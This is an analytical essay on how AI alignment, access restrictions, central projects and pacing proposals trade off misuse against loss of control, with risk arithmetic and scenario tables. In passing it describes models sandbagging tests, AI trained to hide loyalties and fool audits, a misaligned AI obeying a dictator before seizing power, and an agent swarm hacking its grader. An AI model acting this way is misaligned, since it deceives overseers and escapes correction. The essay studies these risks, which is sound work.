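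*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that people are already using alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. For each method, it examines how someone could use it to control information and who would be able to do so. Censorship is far from a catastrophe, but these uses show that alignment methods can serve ends that most alignment researchers would reject. The paper still considers alignment research necessary to prevent serious harm. Its recommendations include competition between models and better audits of what a model has been aligned with.

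#### Who may correct the system?

Corrigibility shows the conflict most clearly, because the ability to correct a system protects people from its mistakes and also lets them redirect it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes that developers aim only for corrigibility. In one of its examples, an agent finds a refrigerator door open and considers closing it to save electricity and keep the food cold. It reasons that its principal, the person it serves, might want the food to get warm but could easily arrange that later, so closing the door would not reduce the principal's power to correct the agent. The agent does not ask whether spoiling the food is a good idea. The same indifference would help a principal who wanted a weapon. The paper acknowledges that its approach needs careful governance to prevent misuse. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a policy paper on how to promote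 alignment, calls this kind of difficulty the "bad principal problem".

One response is to restrict who may correct the AI. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a paper on countering misalignment and misuse while a model is running, reproduces a list of safe behaviours for Anthropic's Claude. One is not to undermine the ability of "legitimate principals" to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems, as far as their role allows. Someone who stole the model's weights would not be a legitimate principal. But the model has to recognise who is legitimate, and a thief who can retrain it may be able to remove the rule.

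Another response is to give the system good values of its own so that it resists misuse. One reader, commenting on Forethought's summary of its work on coups, suggests that developers might then never need to produce a version that simply obeys. Another objects that nobody could fix such a system if its values turned out to be terrible, and that it might start by taking over to enforce them. Friederich similarly proposed AGI that is not aligned with any operator and, a little like a constitutional court, resists takeover by individuals. The same objection applies, because the makers of a system that no tyrant can redirect may also be unable to fix it.

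The risk of misuse also depends on how independently a system acts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that AGI with a settled goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, because it would be cleverer than the people trying to misuse it. A less independent system poses less risk of misalignment but cannot resist misuse in this way. Developers may also not want to build in such resistance, since few customers want an assistant that resists instructions.

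#### Safety without detailed control

Robustness research avoids much of the problem because it aims to make a system's behaviour stable, not to change its goals. If it succeeded completely, users could no longer persuade a model to ignore its safeguards. Robustness could still do harm indirectly, because a robust system with bad goals would be hard to redirect. A tendency of AI systems to preserve their own goals, which researchers usually count as a danger, would likewise make a takeover more likely if the goals were bad, but it might also hinder a plotter trying to change good ones.

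Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call for research on "worst-case AI safety", which would look for ways to make a takeover less likely without giving anyone fine-grained control over what AI systems do. They consider AI control a promising candidate and suggest that it could use information about who is using which systems and how. But AI control may also make misuse easier, since methods that let a company safely get useful work out of a system it doesn't trust could let a dictator do the same.

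### Does better alignment do more harm than good?

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the case Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make for language agents in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. These agents repeatedly consult a language model and keep their goals in text that people can read. A developer can write "organize a Valentine's Day party" instead of designing a mathematical reward, which a system may satisfy in some unintended way.

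Yum accepts that this would make AI easier to align, but to harmful goals as well as good ones. Armies, governments and criminals all have strong incentives to take advantage of that. Yum also mentions mischievous teenagers, people who give reckless orders while drunk, and well-meaning supporters of a party whose leaders turn out to be malicious.

Part of the argument concerns interpretability, the ability to understand why a system acts as it does. An organisation that wanted to make a biological weapon with AI might hesitate for fear of error, but would feel safer going ahead if it could read the agent's plans. Yum points out that the organisation only has to believe it can read them, so overconfidence in alignment could encourage misuse even if the system was unreliable.

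Developers could restrict language agents to responsible users or build them to refuse harmful requests. Yum doubts that either safeguard would work. Hackers and insiders can gain access to the software, malicious people can pretend to be responsible until they get it, and users have repeatedly found ways around refusals. If alignment is already easy for governments and large companies, amateurs might benefit most, though Yum thinks powerful organisations would also gain.

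Yum then argues, more tentatively, that language agents would probably do more harm than good. Human extinction would be permanent, while none of the benefits would last forever. Criminals can release a harmful system immediately, but a cancer-detection system has to pass tests and win approval. Causing damage is also generally easier than keeping something beneficial working. Yum compares the result to Bostrom's thought experiment in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make.

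Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that there may be difficult tradeoffs but rejects this conclusion. An alignment method improves safety if a safe outcome is more likely with it than without it. Many of the benefits and harms on Yum's list, such as better cancer detection and more surveillance, would probably arrive whether or not anyone solved alignment, so they should count only to the extent that alignment changes them. Yum's list also omits catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which language agents are supposed to make less likely.

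Yum argues elsewhere in the paper that misaligned systems are often relatively harmless, giving examples such as a translation program that garbles a name and a virtual assistant that gives useless answers about where to find cheese. As Kirk-Giannini replies, people who fear a misalignment catastrophe are thinking of advanced systems that competently do something nobody intended.

Yum's case that easier alignment helps malicious people is convincing, but easier alignment does more harm than good only if it adds more harm from misuse than it prevents from misalignment. Neither philosopher estimates the two harms. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise conclude that alignment methods could be worth using even if they inevitably made misuse more likely, depending on how much each risk changed.

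### When a human takeover helps AI take over

An attempted coup could increase both the risk of human misuse and the risk of AI takeover, so one risk does not always fall as the other rises. Forethought argues that coups by people with AI and takeovers by AI itself follow similar paths. A commenter defending this work, in the comments on its summary, lists steps that plotters might take to succeed. They might train AI systems to hide their loyalties and pass alignment audits dishonestly. They might also deploy those systems widely without proper safeguards, get them into the army, and carry out an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them or being able to ask independent experts to check them.

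All of this would also help a misaligned system that wanted power. The plotters could hardly ask other people to help watch the AI, because most people would oppose the coup. A misaligned system might even encourage the plotters, since offering ambitious people more power could set humans against one another and increase its own influence. The same commenter compares this strategy to that of the conquistadors. The prospect of a coup may also make companies and states race harder, since the winner could dominate the losers, who would have no protection.

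Another commenter argues that a human takeover could be good news, because it would end the race that makes AI takeover likely. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If the chance of an AI takeover is 20%, the expected loss is 20%. A human takeover that removed this danger would destroy only 10%, so it looks like an improvement.

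A reply in the thread is that successful coups are more likely in futures where alignment has gone well. The plotters have to trust the AI with enormous power, and if it hands that power over to them, it is probably aligned. An AI takeover was therefore unlikely anyway. If its probability was only 2%, the coup would have replaced an expected loss of 2% with a loss of 10%.

That reply has a weakness, because a misaligned system might obey the new dictator while a human figurehead was useful, for example in dealing with foreign governments, and take control later. Its obedience during the coup would then be poor evidence of alignment. But in that case the coup would not have prevented an AI takeover either, so the argument that coups could be good news fails too. The 10% figure is also open to dispute, since the writer of Forethought's summary has argued that one person taking over the world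 might be even worse than AI doing so.

### Measures that reduce both risks

Several safeguards work against both plotters and misaligned AI. Audits can look for hidden loyalty to a person and for hidden goals that nobody intended. Security that stops insiders from tampering with a model's training would also make it harder for a misaligned system to pass its goals to its successors. Clear rules for what AI may do in government and the armed forces give plotters and misaligned AI fewer gaps to exploit. Ngo pairs similar problems in misuse and misalignment, which suggests the same kind of overlap.

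How well these safeguards work depends on who runs them. One commenter on Forethought's summary imagines a leader who responds to the threat of a coup by installing allies to supervise AI companies. Audits by those allies might find misaligned goals but overlook an AI's loyalty to the leader.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find that social measures seldom involve a tradeoff between misalignment and misuse. Less intense competition, outside risk assessments, legal liability and checks on customers could each reduce one risk without raising the other. They take this as a reason to put more weight on such measures than on narrowly technical ones. They expect social conditions to affect misuse more than they affect a sudden AI takeover, because misuse depends on people's motives, resources and supervision, whereas nobody could restrain a sufficiently powerful misaligned system after its release.

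They also propose that papers on alignment methods say briefly whether the method could help malicious people, and that safety tests consider misuse by a model's designers, or by somebody who has stolen it, as well as by its users. A developer that tested only for misuse by customers would miss the people best placed to misuse its system.

Some institutional choices still involve a tradeoff between misalignment and misuse. A government that spends much more on current alignment methods may make AI both safer and easier to misuse. One commenter thinks that most safeguards against coups also help against misaligned AI, but that merging all advanced AI development into one central project would probably make misalignment less likely and a human takeover more likely.

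## What happens to the other routes when access or development is restricted?

A central project is one of several ways to reduce the danger from AI without changing how the systems behave. A company can limit who uses a model, governments can limit how many organisations build advanced AI, and either can slow or stop development. Such restrictions obstruct some routes to catastrophe, but they also determine who keeps the technology in the meantime, which can make other routes easier.

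### Closed and open models

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations, to make their own software more secure. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice was less clear.

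A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls. Users can only send it requests, so the developer can watch for suspicious ones, refuse them and close accounts. This seriously hinders a terrorist who can't build or steal a model.

Restricted access also gives defenders a head start, but only if they repair flaws about as fast as the model finds them. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that the software's maintainers had heard about. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4%. By then the head start was largely over, because in June Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

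Closing a model to the public does much less to reduce the risk of losing control of it, because the developer still runs it. It may also make power concentration easier. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls Mythos Preview proof that AI models are now "tools of global and national strategic consequence". While the restriction lasted, a private company had such a tool and chose who else could use it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that, after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". These companies control the data centres, know best how to use the models, and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

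The gap between leading AI companies and everyone else may be growing. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer think it safe to release their companies' most powerful internal models. Withholding those models prevents customers from misusing them, but it also means that only insiders, and anyone who steals the weights, have them.

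Publishing a model's weights reverses most of these effects. No company or government then has exclusive access to that model, and a state that is behind in AI can catch up a little, which may give it less reason to attack a rival. Citizens could keep AI advisers that their government would like to forbid. However, cheap models that anyone can run may replace workers faster, which could speed up gradual disempowerment. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot monitor the model, shut it down or take it back, whether the danger comes from a terrorist's use of it or from the model's own goals.

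Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried to publish a capable model without its most dangerous skill by removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the model in October 2026 and made the weights public in November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the published model kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

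This is probably because hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so a model that writes good software can work out much of it. Removing training data may help more when the danger comes from specialised facts, such as how to handle a particular pathogen. In either case, anyone with the weights can try to train the model on the missing material.

Restricting access to one company's model also delays misuse more than it prevents it, because the best open models are only some months behind the best closed ones. The delay can still be valuable if people use it to repair software or stockpile vaccines.

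A compromise is to keep models closed but let outsiders see what happens inside the company. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes a plan by Amodei to give independent evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to it. The evaluators could notice a model that misbehaves internally, and perhaps a leader who asks for a version without safeguards. But they would depend on the company for access, and a leader planning a coup would have good reason to keep them away from the relevant work.

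### One project instead of many

Having only one AI developer seems safer if each additional one might be careless, malicious or easy to steal from. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) analyses the most discussed version of this idea, a US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction unless governments intervene.

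They think such a project could apply the same safeguards everywhere and would limit how far dangerous capabilities spread, so they rate the risk of misuse as low. Merging the companies would also end the commercial race between them.

The race between states would continue and might intensify, since other governments would try to catch up or interfere. Barnett and Scher therefore rate the risk of war as high. They also rate the risk of loss of control as high, because the project would be racing to build systems that nobody knows how to steer. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, published in 2026, points out that the project would also struggle to measure its lead, since models may deliberately perform badly on tests. Without knowing its lead, the project could not tell how much time it had for safety work.

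One site is easier to guard against theft than ten, but it is a far more valuable target, and a spy who got in could take everything at once.

Power concentration is the clearest drawback of a single project. Forethought listed exclusive access to advanced AI as a risk factor for a coup, and a single project gives somebody that access by design. Governments could not follow Forethought's suggestion to buy military AI from several suppliers. An engineer who objected to an order could not take a job with a competitor, and no rival company would have a model good enough to check the project's systems for hidden loyalties. A government with the only advanced AI could also depend less on its citizens' work and taxes, as in gradual disempowerment.

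Barnett and Scher's low rating for misuse is compatible with this because their misuse category mainly covers terrorists and other rogue actors. If the head of the project used it to set up a dictatorship, they would count that as authoritarian lock-in, which they rate as high. A reader who looked only at the misuse rating could conclude that a central project makes human abuse of AI unlikely, when it may only change who could abuse it.

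MIRI also objects that the United States would not keep its advantage even if it won. Unless someone has solved alignment, the advanced systems themselves would end up with the power. If the project solved alignment, this objection would no longer apply, but the danger of a coup would remain.

A few developers under common safety rules might avoid the worst of both arrangements. They could watch one another, and none would have a monopoly. But the rules would have to stop them from racing, which has proved hard.

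### How fear of misuse feeds a race

A developer with good intentions can still race to build powerful AI if it thinks that it would use the technology responsibly and that its rivals would not. Building it first then looks like a safety measure, even if the hurry makes an accident more likely.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two companies each have a 50% chance of building the first AI that could dominate the world. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the winner loses control of the system. If the winner keeps control, each company puts the chance of catastrophic misuse at 1% for itself and 20% for its rival. If only one company cuts its testing, its chance of winning rises to 70%, but the chance that the winner loses control rises to 12%. If both cut their testing, each again has a 50% chance of winning, and the chance that the winner loses control is 14%.

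If L is the chance of losing control and w is the company's own chance of winning, the company calculates the total risk as:

L + (1 − L) × (w × 1% + (1 − w) × 20%)

This gives four possible results, as that company sees them.

| | Rival keeps testing | Rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps testing** | 19.5% | 24.6% |
| **Company cuts testing** | 17.9% | 23.0% |

The company and its rival are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each calculates that the world is safer if it cuts its own testing, whatever the other does, so both cut, and by their own estimates the risk rises from 19.5% to 23.0%.

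This result depends on the companies distrusting each other. If each thought the other was as unlikely to misuse AI as it was itself, with a 1% chance, a company that cut its testing alone would raise the risk from about 11% to about 13% and gain nothing. Anything that limits what the winner could do with its power, such as a credible guarantee that nobody could use the system for a coup, would therefore weaken the motive to race and make loss of control less likely too.

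Calling the race suicidal would be unlikely to persuade such a company, because at a 10% risk of losing control it sees a real benefit in winning. A better argument is that no company has the right to impose that risk on everyone else, though this is an argument for the public and governments more than for the company.

### Amodei's proposals for pacing

In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that even a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. But in July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the American government for tools to slow AI down if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

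By September Amodei had changed his mind, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had become much better at helping to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and this could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers.

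Amodei also thinks researchers could now make good use of a slowdown. He thinks it was fair to object in 2023 that nobody would know what to do with the time, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he thinks one or two extra years of research could greatly reduce the risk.

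The September plan had three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation. It would require developers to assess risks and submit to testing, and would let the government block a model's training or release. The most novel part is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could be used to help build the next one.

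Anthropic has started on a smaller scale by itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, lists the main steps:

- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for work on safety and security.
- Anthropic has postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January at the earliest.
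- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic could end them.

Pacing addresses loss of control most directly, because it gives researchers more time to learn what a new model does before that model helps make its successor. The pause in releases targets misuse. Slower progress would also give workers and governments more time to respond to gradual disempowerment, but it would not change the incentive to replace people.

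The effect on war and power concentration depends largely on who else slows down. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Three successive 90-day waits would take about nine months, which could use up the whole lead if China did not also slow down, although developers would lose less of it if they did other useful work while waiting. Amodei proposes combining cooperation with continued chip export controls. The controls could preserve the lead, but they may also convince the Chinese government that pacing is a way to keep it behind, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

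The power to block a model could also be abused. A president might use it to favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would limit the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. This limit makes political abuse harder, but it also means that a regulator could not block a model because it would help someone seize power.

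VandeHei and Allen report that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who co-founded and lead OpenAI, proposed a different kind of restriction, with shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that humans may be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it is far beyond human understanding.

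### Opposition to pacing

Critics of pacing disagree with Amodei for different reasons. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, has attacked the proposals twice. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September he asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. A company can slow down alone without permission, as Anthropic has since shown. But in the example of the two companies, a company that keeps testing while its rival cuts corners calculates that doing so makes the world less safe. Amodei adds that companies would need government support for some forms of coordination because these are legally difficult.

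In November Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Sacks argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers part of this objection. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, because people can download them and remove most of their safeguards. Exempting small models would leave people able to misuse them in this way, while regulating them could drive small developers out of business and leave fewer companies in control of AI.

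Other critics want regulation but do not trust the person proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects that Anthropic is winning the race and should not decide how fast everyone else may develop AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes a coordinated slowdown, ABC News reports. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

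Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September essay within hours, and the main laboratories later signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. Eleven weeks after the first essay, there were no new laws.

The harshest criticism came from people who worry about AI risk, along with some who mostly do not. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and other signatories published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control while the company "races to build it first", and of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks,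 2026) reports that the statement drew more than 1,000 signatures and that the share sale raised over $81 billion.

The signatories could agree that Anthropic should not accumulate so much power, but they disagree about whether anyone should slow down AI development. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that they include Guillaume Verdon, known as Beff Jezos, who belongs to a movement for faster AI development. Nate Soares also signed, and he is the president of MIRI, which wants a global halt.

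In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and its rivals copy them. He denies that the strategy is to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He concedes that a race to the top works best for the leading company and that being in the lead accelerates the field. The signatories can fairly say that setting a good example does not cancel out the acceleration. But if Anthropic stopped, its rivals would continue, so this objection is a stronger argument for rules that bind everyone than for Anthropic stopping alone.

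### Would a halt close every route?

Amodei still considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Barnett and Scher think it is the only acceptable course. They compare four ways in which the world might respond to advanced AI:

- **Off switch and halt.** Countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, which Barnett and Scher call an off switch. They eventually use it to halt frontier development and deployment until researchers can justify resuming.
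- **US National Project.** The American government races to dominate AI.
- **Light touch.** Private companies continue to develop AI with little government intervention.
- **Threat of sabotage.** Countries keep AI at a safe level by threatening to sabotage any rival that goes too far.

They rate each scenario for four risks.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Authoritarian or other bad lock-in |
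|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements. Gradual disempowerment has no separate column, though they expect a halt to slow the disruption of society. The halt is the only scenario without a high rating, but by their account it still leaves some routes open.

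In the sabotage scenario, a safeguard on one route can weaken the protection on another. The scenario requires security at AI projects to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough for foreign governments to monitor the projects and interfere. If a company made its systems impossible to penetrate, they would be much better protected against theft, but its country's rivals could no longer tell how advanced its AI was and might attack its data centres because they feared it was far ahead.

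In the light-touch scenario, companies would probably release very capable open models. Some people hope that heavy investment in defensive technology would offset the risk, but Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

#### Enforcement and the powers it requires

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which makes it possible to monitor. MIRI describes the supply chain for these chips as brittle, so controlling them is promising for now, but it warns that this will become much less so if the supply chain expands before controls are in place. Better algorithms could also let people train dangerous models with far fewer chips. MIRI would therefore restrict the publication of some algorithmic improvements and steer key researchers towards safer work.

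Monitoring chips has much in common with monitoring nuclear material, but restricting what scientists publish and work on reaches further into people's lives, and a government could use such powers against its critics. An inspector who knows what every large data centre is computing would also know a great deal about companies and other states. Giving these powers to an international body with many members would make abuse harder, but it might also delay the response to an urgent violation.

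This is one reason why lock-in gets a medium rating even under a halt. MIRI grants that any safe path probably leaves fewer parties in control of AI. It thinks the danger is greater if a halt comes after one country has gained a decisive advantage, because that country could then lock in its advantage. MIRI considers the risk relatively low if countries build the off switch together before any country gains such an advantage. A national project that plans to pause once it is safely ahead would therefore be following the more dangerous order.

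#### Countries that refuse

The low rating for war depends on broad cooperation. If a nuclear-armed state refused to join, or trained a model in secret, the others could impose sanctions or cut off its supply of chips. If that failed, they might sabotage its data centres, which would bring back much of the danger of the sabotage scenario. A halt could reduce the risk of war if nearly every powerful state wants it, but could increase the risk if a few states impose it on the rest.

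A halt may be easier to enforce than an ordinary arms treaty in one respect, because a state that cheats risks destroying itself as well as others if loss of control is as likely as Barnett and Scher think. But this deters only leaders who believe it, and a government that thinks it can control AI will be as tempted to cheat as it would be under any other arms treaty. An AI disaster might change their minds, though MIRI does not want to rely on a warning that may never come.

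#### Models that already exist

A halt on frontier AI could include withdrawing closed models, which their developers can switch off, but nobody can withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its weights may be on computers anywhere. Barnett and Scher gave misuse a low rating in May 2025, before anyone had published a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A halt now would prevent the release of still more dangerous models, but criminals could keep using those already published and perhaps improve them with modest further training.

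During a halt, existing systems could also keep replacing workers and helping governments watch their citizens, though probably more slowly than better models would. Gradual disempowerment would therefore be less likely, but still possible.

#### What the world would give up

Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, while Barnett and Scher say that reaching the necessary understanding of AI could take decades. If both claims are right, a halt would leave many people to die of diseases that AI could have cured. MIRI would allow specialised systems for biology and medicine to continue, which would prevent some of these deaths, though nobody can estimate well in advance how many. Regulators would also have to decide which systems are specialised enough, and an exemption for biology could let through tools that help people design pathogens.

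How people weigh these drawbacks depends largely on how likely they think loss of control is. Barnett and Scher regard it as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, so they can accept major drawbacks and a moderate risk of lock-in to prevent it. Amodei believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Someone who shares his confidence will find it harder to justify worldwide monitoring or decades without new frontier models.

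The off switch needs less agreement than the halt. Barnett and Scher argue that humanity should at least be able to stop AI development if it decides to, and people who doubt that a halt will ever be necessary could support that. They would still have to accept the monitoring an off switch requires and decide who may use the switch.

Barnett and Scher themselves list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt, because a halt is meant to end. If it lasted until researchers had solved alignment, loss of control would be much less likely when development resumed, but the world would still need protection against coups and war.

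## Does the arithmetic of risk require closing every route?

If a plan closes one route, as a halt might, its benefit depends on how likely the other routes are and on whether closing that one makes them more or less likely.

Consider four routes with invented probabilities: 10% for loss of control, 8% for a coup that leads to lasting power concentration, 5% for misuse by terrorists and 2% for war. Assume for now that they are independent, so that learning whether one of them ends in catastrophe would tell us nothing about the others. Humanity has to escape all four, and the chance of doing so is the product of the separate chances. The total risk is whatever remains:

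P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here that is 1 − (0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.98), or 22.9%. Adding the four probabilities gives 25%, which is too high because it double-counts futures in which more than one route would have ended in catastrophe.

| What a plan does | Loss of control | Coup | Misuse | War | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 22.9% |
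| Closes the largest route | 0% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 14.3% |
| Halves every route | 5% | 4% | 2.5% | 1% | 12.0% |
| Closes the largest, but makes a coup more likely | 0% | 18% | 5% | 2% | 23.7% |

Closing the largest route lowers the total by 8.6 percentage points, not 10, because some of the futures that avoid that catastrophe would end in another. Halving the risk from every route lowers the total slightly more, even though all four stay open. The bottom row has a higher total than doing nothing. In this example, a plan that eliminates loss of control lowers the total only if it keeps the chance of a coup below 17.2%.

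The arithmetic therefore does not require a plan to close every route. But the total risk can never be lower than the risk from the largest route left open, so how many routes need work depends on how much risk people will accept. Closing the largest route would be enough for someone who accepts a 15% risk, but even closing the two largest would not get the total below 5%, because misuse and war would together still pose a 6.9% risk.

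There is also little reason to work on a route just because it is the largest. Cutting the risk from loss of control by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.86 points, and cutting the risk from war by one point lowers it by 0.79. The resources needed to remove a point probably vary far more than that, so it makes sense to look for the reductions that need the fewest.

### Routes that share a cause

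Real routes are not independent, because pressures such as competition affect several at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an intense race to build AI, which would make every route more likely. The next table uses invented numbers that average out to the original four.

| | With a race | Without a race | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Coup | 15% | 1% | 8% |
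| Misuse | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| War | 3.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| At least one of the four | 38.8% | 4.4% | 21.6% |

The average total risk is a little lower than 22.9%, because the catastrophes now tend to occur in the same futures. The value of different plans changes much more. Closing loss of control would leave a total risk of 13.9%, while preventing the race would leave 4.4%, even though it closes no route.

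At one extreme, the smaller catastrophes would threaten only futures in which loss of control would also have happened. The total risk would then be just 10%, but closing loss of control would lower it only to 8%, because the risk of a coup would remain. At the other extreme, no two routes would threaten the same future, and the total would be 25%. If we know the four probabilities but not how the routes are related, we can say only that the total is between 10% and 25%.

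### Layers of defence

A catastrophe can happen through any one open route, but only if every layer of defence on that route fails. If the layers are independent, we find the chance of that by multiplying their individual chances of failing. Four independent routes with a 50% chance of catastrophe each give a total risk of 93.75%, whereas four independent layers on a single route, each with a 50% chance of failing, have only a 6.25% chance of all failing.

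Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the risk depends on whether safety techniques fail independently. A single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. But if they all fail in the same conditions, the risk is 10%, which is worse than with the single technique.

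To find out which case is closer to reality, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that learns early in training to feign good behaviour. The easiest techniques to use include training on human feedback, training on another model's feedback, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. These techniques share almost all their weaknesses. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses would probably make systems less capable or more expensive, so companies have less reason to adopt them. One such technique is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act.

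Dung and Mai base this comparison on argument rather than experiment, and call it exploratory. If it is roughly right, a mediocre technique that fails under different conditions from the existing ones may add more safety than a better technique that fails whenever they do.

A planner who assumes that the routes to catastrophe are independent will slightly overestimate the total risk if the routes tend to lead to catastrophe together. Assuming that layers of safeguards fail independently could be a much larger mistake, because it underestimates the risk if they tend to fail together.

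### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, use layers to estimate the probability that AI destroys humanity, often called P(doom). They describe four ways in which humanity might survive for the next few thousand years:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
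- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight.** Some extremely powerful AI does want to destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

Humanity survives if any one of these comes true. Doom includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not include a world where AI governs but leaves people free in their private lives, though many would count that as permanent disempowerment.

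Each story has its own difficulty. A technical plateau seems unlikely given the money and talent going into AI, and AI systems may speed up the research. A ban needs rivals to cooperate when each would gain by defecting. Alignment has to overcome competition for resources and AI's possible resistance to human control. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time, because a system with a 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year would have a 63% chance of failing within a thousand years.

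Cappelen and colleagues start with the chance that a technical plateau does not happen. They multiply this by the chance that a ban fails if there is no technical plateau, then by the chance that alignment fails if both the plateau and the ban have failed, and so on. The table shows the results for five imaginary people. Each percentage is the chance that a story comes true if the ones to its left do not.

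| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
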